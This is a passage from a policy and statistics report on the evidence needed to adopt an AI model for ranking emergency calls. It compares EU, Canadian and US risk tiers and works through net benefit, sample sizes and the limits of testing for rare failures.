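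The FDA's draft is also unclear about which types of risk count, which matters for the heatwave study. Al-Faruque reports that the Duke Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked the agency to clarify this, noting that the draft's examples concern risk to patients while other parts seem to imply a broader idea of risk. A false finding about heatwaves harms no patient directly, but a good deal of later work might rely on it.

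### When human review lowers the grade

Under this method, a human check can lower the influence rating and therefore the amount of evidence required. This makes sense only if the check catches errors. Suppose the call-risk model places 20 critically ill patients in the lowest priority group. If dispatchers notice 16 of them, four patients remain in danger, compared with 18 if dispatchers notice only two. A manager who knew only that a dispatcher reviewed every ranking might rate influence as low in both cases.

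Human review is a strong check in the vial example because staff measure the volume without relying on the model's answer. A dispatcher who sees the model's ranking first is less independent, since people tend to follow a machine's suggestion. This difference matters at step 7, where a drug maker may lower a model's influence by adding other evidence. A second, independent measurement is a good reason to lower that influence. Adding a button for dispatchers to confirm each ranking would change very little, even if the dispatch centre's paperwork then described the model as advisory.

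A centre can measure influence by counting how often the output changes what dispatchers do. Influence may be lower than expected. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, the cardiac arrest alerts seem to have changed few decisions. Until a centre has these counts, it should rate influence as if dispatchers will always accept the model's output.

### What the two ratings can miss

The ratings leave out the number of people affected unless somebody adds it. At one centre, a model that misses 20 critical calls in every 10,000 may miss 20 a month. A national service that handles 10 million calls with the same model would miss 20,000. Both uses get the same rating because the consequence of each error is the same. The FDA asks drug makers to consider the severity and probability of a harm, but neither measures how many people are exposed.

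A risk rating can also overlook how hard an error is to reverse. A manager can correct a staffing error within hours, whereas a ministry may need years to move an ambulance station. The table above reflects this difference only in its consequence ratings, which another assessor might base solely on the harm to a single patient. Time pressure matters too, because a reviewer who has a minute rather than a day usually cannot look for other evidence. The IMDRF includes urgency in its definition of a critical situation, and the FDA considers it in separate rules for device software.

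A centre can deal with these gaps by recording, beside each grade, how many people the system will affect in a year, how long a wrong decision would take to undo, and how long a reviewer has to act. It can then ask for more evidence than the grade alone suggests.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more basic objection to grids that combine a hazard's frequency with its severity. He showed that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also give the same grade to very different risks, or a higher grade to the smaller of two risks.

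Grids of influence and consequence have the same weakness. Suppose influence is the share of the model's errors that lead to a wrong decision, with "low" meaning under a third and "high" over two-thirds. Suppose consequence is the number of deaths per 100 wrong decisions, with "high" meaning more than 10. Three invented uses would then compare as follows:

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Grade | Deaths per 100 model errors |
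|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (low) | 60 (high) | Medium | 18 |
| B | 70% (high) | 11 (high) | High | 7.7 |
| C | 1% (low) | 11 (high) | Medium | 0.11 |

Use A has a lower grade than use B, although it causes more than twice as many deaths per error. Use A also has the same grade as use C, although it is about 160 times as deadly. Cox found that grids can perform worse than chance when one factor tends to fall as the other rises. This pattern may well occur with AI, because organisations often keep the closest human control over decisions with the most serious consequences.

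Defenders of the method can reply that a coarse grade is meant to start a discussion, and the regulators' procedures support them. The FDA expects to give drug makers feedback on their risk rating before they carry out their plans. The European Medicines Agency requires a justification for every rating and describes its assessment table as a tool for communication between drug developers and regulators. In such a discussion, someone could point out that use A is deadlier than use B and ask for more evidence.

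The reply is weaker where nobody has that discussion, for instance when a buyer enters "medium" on a form that determines which tests the supplier must run. A dispatch centre with no regulator to consult can write down the estimates behind each rating, as in the table of invented uses, and ask somebody outside the project to challenge them. If the estimates and the rating conflict, the centre should go by the estimates.

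## Find the legal or administrative tier for each use

Lawmakers or a central government may already have placed a dispatch centre's use of an AI system in a risk tier, a class of uses that carry the same requirements under a law, policy or standard. Those requirements apply whatever risk grade the centre chose by its own judgement. Three public regimes set their tiers differently. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making scores each system with a questionnaire. Under the US federal memorandum M-25-21, the tier depends on how much a decision relies on the system's output. The AI Act covers both companies and public bodies, while the Canadian and American rules bind only federal bodies.

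### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Commission explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it can be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. Point 5(d) lists systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients.

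A use on the list can still escape the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
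- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

None of the four grounds applies if the system profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including predicting their health. The call-risk model makes such a prediction about every patient, so its provider probably could not rely on any of the grounds when the model is used to rank calls, even if dispatchers treated the estimate only as preparation.

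Splitting the product up would not help either. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that connected systems may count as one under the Commission's draft guidelines. A supplier could not sell the risk-estimating and list-sorting parts separately and describe each as a narrow procedural task. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must register the system.

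Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) outlines the duties that come with the high-risk tier. The provider must manage the risks of the specific product, write detailed technical documentation, and assess, or have an outside body assess, whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It then declares conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The deployer, here the dispatch centre, has lighter duties, such as telling affected people about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

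The Act requires a system like the call-risk model to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no minimum and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply. But the European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published. A provider can therefore work out that its system is high-risk but cannot yet look up an accepted way to show that the system is accurate enough.

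EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because the standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Legal 500 points out that these dates will not move if the standards are late again. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public dispatch centre that began ranking calls in early 2027 could therefore continue for two years and eight months after the rules start before it had to meet them, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

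The Commission's interpretation of the list may also change. It had not adopted its final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised them by the end of the year. The vendor expects the authorities that enforce the Act to start from the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them will need to document its reasoning well.

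### How a small change of use moves the EU tier

The European Commission has published examples for emergency services. Several of them describe similar software in different roles.

| System | Tier | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and identifies keywords | Outside the list | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Models how wildfires might spread, or identifies flood-prone regions | Outside the list | It has no link to dispatching |
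| Interprets weather data before a probable emergency to help position firefighters | On the list but exempt | The task is preparatory, and analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to place staff | High-risk | Its output is decisive for where crews go, although staff still decide |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker notice a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
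| Identifies life-threatening cases among calls still waiting for an answer | High-risk | It classifies calls, although the call-taker sets the priority |

A fire service could move one wildfire model through three of these positions without changing its code. As a general forecast, the model is outside the list. If analysts use it to prepare a plan for placing crews, it is on the list but exempt. If it recommends where to place them, it is high-risk. The last step may be hard to notice in practice, because there is little difference between preparing a decision and recommending one when a map shows one valley in red and the commander has ten minutes to decide.

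People check the output in both the exempt case and the high-risk cases, so human review alone cannot explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on how close the output comes to being the decision. Legal 500 also concludes from the draft guidelines that high-risk systems must have human oversight, and that having it does not take a system out of the high-risk tier.

A transcription tool that picks out the words "not breathing" falls outside the high-risk list, while an assistant that treats the same words as a sign of a medical emergency is high-risk. The Commission makes this distinction because the transcription tool leaves the judgement to the call-taker. But a tool that transcribes those words wrongly could do as much harm as an assistant that fails to raise an alert, so a centre that buys the transcription tool should find out how often it gets critical phrases wrong, even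 though the high-risk rules do not apply.

The Commission also limits some of its triage examples to systems that do not perform clinical assessment or diagnosis. A system that does may count as a medical device, and could then need an outside assessor and fall under the later date of August 2028. The call-risk model is close to this boundary because it estimates a patient's chance of dying. Its supplier should settle early whether it is a medical device, because evidence for one takes years to collect.

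### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's directive applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada, the directive covers a system even if it only supplies a score or summary to an officer who makes the final decision. It does not cover a program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

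Within that scope, a department finds the level by completing the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce risk, worth up to 75. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. If the score for risk-reducing measures is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score.
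3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV from 76%.

The level determines how much outside scrutiny and human control the system needs. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, as the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of those amendments, set out these requirements:

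| Level | Peer review | Final human decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | None | Not required | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | At least one expert | Not required | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | At least one expert | Required | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | At least two experts | Required | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

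Most of this predates the draft. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same number of reviewers, the same rule on final decisions and the same approvals at levels III and IV. It required no approval at levels I and II. Departments should take the exact wording from the adopted text.

The draft also added accuracy to what departments must test before launch, where the 2023 version listed only bias and other sources of unfairness. It required them to record how often staff override the system, which would help a dispatch centre measure model influence.

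Oddly, the deduction for risk-reducing measures can remove the requirement that a person make each final decision. Suppose a department gives the call-risk model 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. This puts the model at level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department also scores 60 of the 75 points for risk-reducing measures, the 15% deduction lowers the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%. The model is then at level II and may decide alone. Any raw score from 51% to about 59% can drop from level III to level II in this way.

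Some of those measures probably make the system safer. But the questions also cover consultation and privacy, which do little to help a patient the model has wrongly placed at the bottom of the list.

A serious danger can also have too little effect on the total score. The 20 questions about a system's impact are worth at most 52 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to all of them, and no other points, would score 31% and reach only level II. Real systems would also score points on other questions, but the questions about data alone are worth up to 55 points, more than those about impact. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk, a department can get a lower score by not knowing the answer.

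A department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results. Publication gives some protection because outsiders can challenge an answer that looks too favourable. From level II upwards, experts must also review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it.

### The US test: a principal basis for the decision

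The White House's budget office set the American rules in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety.

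The memorandum also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and the assessment of patients' risk in health care. An official who believes that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time.

Human oversight alone does not keep a use out of the high-impact group, but the weight of other evidence can, because AI may contribute to a life-or-death decision without being a principal basis for it. The definition therefore combines the drug and device regulators' two ratings, model influence and decision consequence, and a use must be high enough on both to qualify.

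Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency without access to the model can send it queries, or give the vendor test data and get the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the quality of the data, and the costs. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named person signs to accept the risk.
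3. Monitor the system for worse performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

The first two matter most for an evidence standard. The impact assessment sensibly uses the agency's existing process as the comparator, but the agency may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements. An agency could therefore meet the requirement without counting how many critical calls the model and the dispatchers each miss.

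If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI or obtain a waiver. The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a new certification each year, a report to the budget office within 30 days and a public summary with reasons.

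### The call-risk model under the three regimes

Local bodies run most ambulance services, so the Canadian and American rules would rarely apply to a real dispatch centre. For the comparison, suppose that federal bodies run the services in both countries, and that Canada's government lawyers count sending an ambulance as an administrative decision.

| Use | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | US memorandum |
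|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study of heatwaves | Outside: not a listed use | Outside: research | Outside: research |
| Pilot at one dispatch centre | High-risk use, with special rules for tests in real conditions | Covered: the output affects real callers | High-impact if the estimate is a principal basis for raising a priority, but small certified pilots are exempt from the minimum practices |
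| Staffing advice for a hospital | Probably outside, like bed planning | Outside: no decision about a client | Probably not high-impact: planners also use other evidence |
| Advice to a ministry on ambulance stations | Probably outside: no link to live dispatching | Outside: policy advice | High-impact if the estimates are a principal basis for choosing the sites |
| Automatic dispatch | High-risk | Covered; not allowed at level III or IV without a final human decision | High-impact |
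| Ranking callers in a surge | High-risk, although a dispatcher chooses | Covered; the dispatcher's choice can serve as the final human decision | High-impact: with under a minute, a dispatcher has little else to go on |

The regimes differ mainly in how they treat human involvement. Suppose the centre with automatic dispatch adds a dispatcher who must approve every ambulance. In the EU, the system remains high-risk. In Canada, the system stays in scope, and at levels III and IV it can run only with that approval. In the United States, the tier changes only if the dispatcher bases the decision mainly on something else, such as a conversation with the caller. If the dispatcher approves whatever appears on the screen, the output is still a principal basis for the decision.

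The regimes also differ most on what a service may do with automatic dispatch. The EU's high-risk rules require oversight but not a human decision in every case. M-25-21 allows for automated safety mechanisms that have to act before anyone can approve the action, as long as the agency works out suitable oversight. Canada's rule is stricter at the upper levels, and it may lead to more deaths if waiting for approval delays ambulances more often than it prevents mistakes. A centre would have to measure how often each happens to find out.

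A use outside the tiers is not necessarily low-risk. The ministry's use received a high grade under the FDA's method, yet it probably falls outside both the EU's high-risk tier and Canada's directive.

### How American agencies applied their tier

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to introduce the minimum practices. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the outcome that month in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

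Some agencies had done most of the compliance work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the practices no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply.

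NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but the agency's own inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its agents use one of the most disputed high-impact systems, an app for photographing people and checking their identity against a database. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

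Two agencies moved systems out of the high-impact group. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI system for managing records. It told FedScoop that it was routinely checking the status of AI uses across its offices, but gave no specific reason for this change. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

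These changes may well have been right. Office assistants and records software are seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's health or rights, and their first classification may have been too cautious. But without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the deadline. M-25-21 requires an agency to explain publicly why it has removed a use on the memo's presumed list from the group, but does not clearly require an explanation for other uses.

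Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches old documents for lessons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the department had classified it as not high-impact. With so few waivers, reclassification probably deserves more attention for now. It exempts a tool from all seven practices, whereas a waiver covers only the practices it names and must be renewed each year.

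### Fixed categories or case-by-case grading

A fixed list is predictable, because a supplier can read Annex III before writing any code and a buyer can check the supplier's claim against the same text. The list also covers the surge ranking however well its human review is documented. But similar tools on either side of a boundary get very different treatment, as the wildfire and keyword examples show, and a dangerous use that nobody thought to list gets no special treatment.

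Grading is more flexible than a list. The US definition can cover the ministry's choice of ambulance stations, which the EU's list probably does not. But every judgement is a chance to argue for a lower grade, and the people making it often want to use the system. In Canada, the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its questionnaire, and US agencies classify their own systems. The EU's list doesn't remove this problem entirely, because providers assess for themselves whether an Article 6(3) exception applies. However, the rule on profiling prevents a system like the call-risk model from using those exceptions.

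Fixed categories seem better than grading for decisions where an error can kill somebody within hours. Overly broad categories make some suppliers do unnecessary tests and paperwork, but that is less serious than the risk that nobody looks for deaths because a use was graded too low. Grading suits uses whose harm is slower and harder to foresee, such as advice on where to build.

The presumed categories in M-25-21 come close to combining the two. A listed use starts in the upper tier, and an official has to argue in writing to remove it. But nobody has to measure whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. Counting overrides would help. An agency whose dispatchers override five of 1,000 rankings could hardly argue that other evidence decides who gets the ambulance. The argument is much more plausible if they override 400, though the agency would also have to ask why its dispatchers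 disagree with the model so often.

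## Work out how much evidence is enough

Few laws or policies specify how accurate a system must be, so a dispatch centre has to set its own acceptance criteria and work out how many calls it takes to show that the call-risk model meets them.

### Why the evidence depends on the cost of error

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Nobody can verify a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. People should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If Rudner is right, nobody can call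 the call-risk model "accurate enough" without saying what it is for.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) agrees that the stakes matter but draws a different conclusion. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify injecting a pet monkey but not a child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less risky use. Jeffrey proposes that scientists report the probability and let each user decide, or else make a separate decision for each use.

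Reporting probabilities for the call-risk model would mean one shared evidence report and six sets of acceptance criteria. Researchers might accept a sensitivity of 80% for their heatwave study, while a dispatch centre reading the same report might insist on 95%. This is cheaper than six separate studies and keeps the supplier from deciding how many missed patients a service should tolerate.

Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not "accept" probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view.

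*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows how the problem arises in practice. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and their tumour counts differed each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classifying doubtful growths as cancer may impose needless costs on industry, while dismissing them as harmless may leave the public with too little protection. The state of Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses caused visible liver damage that could have revealed it.

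A test of the call-risk model involves similar choices. Suppose the model flags 180 of 200 critical calls, but the analysts cannot trace what happened to 300 other callers, so they count them all as not critical. If ten of those callers died at home after the model failed to flag them, the true sensitivity is 180 out of 210, or 86%, instead of 90%. The difference may not matter to a hospital planning its shifts, but it could matter to a service that sends ambulances automatically.

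Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. Brian MacGillivray rejects it for risk assessment. In a reply described in *Comment: Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, 2020), Hicks and two colleagues accept that MacGillivray's criticisms defeat some versions of the argument but maintain that its central concern survives. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policy makers.

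A shared report still seems the best starting point, provided it lets users undo the analysts' choices. It should give the model's estimate and the outcome for every call, or at least results at several thresholds, and show how the results change if doubtful cases are classified the other way. Some uses will also need their own study, for example of how dispatchers behave during a surge.

### The threshold for acting

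The cost of error also determines when to act on an estimate. Let p be the chance that a caller is critically ill. Let B be the net benefit of sending an ambulance at once to somebody who is, and C the net cost of sending one to somebody who is not. Sending the ambulance is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

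p > C ÷ (C + B)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for medical treatment. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so a service has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

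The ratio can change with circumstances even if a service's values stay the same. During a surge, an unnecessary trip keeps an ambulance from another patient who is waiting, so C and the threshold both rise. B depends on how much the action helps. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same logic, a rural service whose ambulances arrive too late to help many patients would have a higher threshold than a city service. That result is uncomfortable, and it may be better to respond by moving an ambulance station than by changing the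 threshold.

Changing the threshold changes the model's error rates. Suppose the call-risk model's 180 correct flags and 980 false alarms per 10,000 calls came from a threshold of 5%. At 25%, it might flag 100 critical calls and 147 others. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 50%, and specificity would rise from 90% to 98.5%. A test at one threshold is therefore not evidence of how the model performs at the other. If the centre saved every estimate, it can recalculate the error rates from its records. It still needs a new study of its dispatchers, who may respond differently when alerts are rarer and more often right.

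### Net benefit

It is hard to judge by eye whether 80 more critical patients are worth 833 more false alarms. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that combines the two, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold. A true positive is a flagged critical call, and a false positive is a false alarm. At a threshold of 5%, t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms offset the benefit of finding one critical patient. The call-risk model's net benefit per 10,000 calls is then 180 − 980/19, or about 128, which is equivalent to finding 128 critical patients with no false alarms.

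The table compares five strategies per 10,000 calls. The row for dispatchers again assumes that they send an ambulance at once to 2,000 callers, including 150 of the 200 who are critically ill.

| Strategy | Critical calls flagged | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs 19 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send to everybody | 200 | 9,800 | −316 | −3,067 |
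| Dispatchers alone | 150 | 1,850 | 53 | −467 |
| Model, flagging above 5% | 180 | 980 | 128 | −147 |
| Model, flagging above 25% | 100 | 147 | 92 | 51 |

If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the model does best at the 5% threshold. If a miss is only as bad as three, using that threshold is worse than sending no ambulances, even though the model is just as accurate. The dispatchers' row also provides a check on the ratio. They send about 12 unneeded ambulances for each one that a critical patient needs, so a manager who claims that a miss is only as bad as three false alarms is contradicting the service's daily practice.

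Net benefit can reverse a judgement based on the c-statistic. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, with c-statistics of 0.67 and 0.61. Neither model had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

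The measure is limited because it counts every critical patient equally and assumes that somebody acts on every flag. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial often did not act on them.

### How many calls a test needs

Suppose the centre expects a sensitivity of about 90% and wants to measure it to within three percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of critical calls:

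n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

Here s is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With s = 0.9 and d = 0.03, n is 385 critical calls. Only 2% of calls are critical, so the centre must collect about 19,250 calls to get that many. The same calls would measure specificity to within half a percentage point, because nearly all of them are non-critical.

A different calculation applies to dangerous failures, meaning critical calls that the model places in the lowest priority group. A centre may want to show that these are very rare, and the best result it can hope for is a test with none. If each critical call has a chance p of a dangerous failure, the chance of n critical calls in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The centre needs this chance to be no more than 5% when p is at the limit it wants to rule out:

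(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, n is 299. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ p.

| What the centre wants to show | Critical calls | All calls at a 2% base rate | Time at 10,000 calls a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 3 weeks |
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 3 points | 385 | 19,250 | 2 months |
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 1 point | 3,458 | 172,900 | 17 months |
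| Sensitivity near 50%, within 3 points | 1,068 | 53,400 | 5 months |
| Dangerous failures below 1%, none observed | 299 | 14,950 | 6 weeks |
| Dangerous failures below 0.1%, none observed | 2,995 | 149,750 | 15 months |

A test needs more calls when critical calls are rarer. Among callers still waiting after dispatchers have dealt with the urgent cases, only about 0.6% are critically ill, so finding 385 critical calls would require about 61,600 waiting callers. A test also needs more calls if the centre wants a separate result for each group of patients. If 5% of critical callers need an interpreter, a test with 385 critical calls will include about 19 such callers, and the margin of error for this group will be roughly 13 points.

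The calculation for dangerous failures rests on several assumptions:

- The test calls are a fair sample of the calls the model will handle. A test in spring says little about a winter with a severe flu outbreak.
- The calls are independent. Twelve calls about the same car crash don't count as twelve tests.
- The chance of failure stays constant, so nobody may change the model or its cut-offs during the test.
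- The centre learns the outcome of every call. A patient who dies at home after the model gave them the lowest priority must not drop out of the data.

The 95% means that a model with a dangerous failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a model that passes has a rate below 1%.

A single failure ends the test. Restarting the count after each failure until the model gets through 299 critical calls in a row would not be a valid test, because even a poor model would pass eventually. If the centre wants to allow for one failure, it must decide this in advance and test 473 critical calls. Even a good model, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 critical calls without a failure.

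The call-risk model would not pass if every call it left unflagged at the 5% threshold went into the lowest group. It misses one critical call in ten at that threshold, so it would have a 95% chance of at least one dangerous failure in the first 29 critical calls. To pass, the centre would have to reserve the lowest group for callers with much smaller estimated risks, which would leave more patients competing within the higher groups.

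Whether 1% is low enough depends partly on scale. For a national service with 10 million calls a year, 1% would mean 2,000 dangerous failures, and 0.1% would mean 200. A service that plans to remove human review has more reason to require the lower figure, because no dispatcher would catch the failures.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy running continuously would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

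Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, then under the paper's assumptions the program has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. Someone who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure.

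Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are rarer. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This concern is greater for a model that learns from data, because retraining it to correct one kind of call may change its estimates for all the others.

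Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can run tests quickly. The call-risk model looks like one of these, since at two seconds a call it could process 150,000 archived calls in under four days. But the centre would still need nearly 3,000 critical calls with known outcomes, all recent enough to resemble today's, and it can't get those by using faster computers.

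A supplier might offer to generate millions of artificial calls instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but warn that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the method of telling right answers from wrong ones. With artificial calls, somebody has to decide which simulated patients would have died, and real callers may describe their symptoms in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

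They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to their earlier paper, that one numerical limit applies to all software. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and what they already know about similar systems. A single dispatch centre can easily test for a dangerous failure rate of 1%, and can also test for 0.1%, though this takes longer. Testing for 0.01% would take about 30,000 critical calls, or more than 12 years.

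### What Bayesian methods can add

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which sets out how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. This lets a centre count other evidence, such as a test elsewhere or the supplier's record. The danger is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior and little on the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, engineers need a typical failure-free period of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. They can reach the required confidence only if they more or less believed, before testing, that the system would meet the million-hour requirement.

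A supplier's record is usually too short to justify such a belief. If its last n products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

Conservative Bayesian methods reduce the danger by asking for only part of a prior and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose earlier evidence makes a centre 80% confident that the dangerous failure rate is at most 0.1%, and it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. The least favourable assumption is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is just above 1%. After n critical calls without a failure, the centre's confidence is then at least:

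0.8 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 173 critical calls, compared with 299 in the simple test. It also gives the centre a probability that the rate is low enough, which people often mistakenly think the simple test provides. But if the centre started out only 50% confident, it would need 326 calls.

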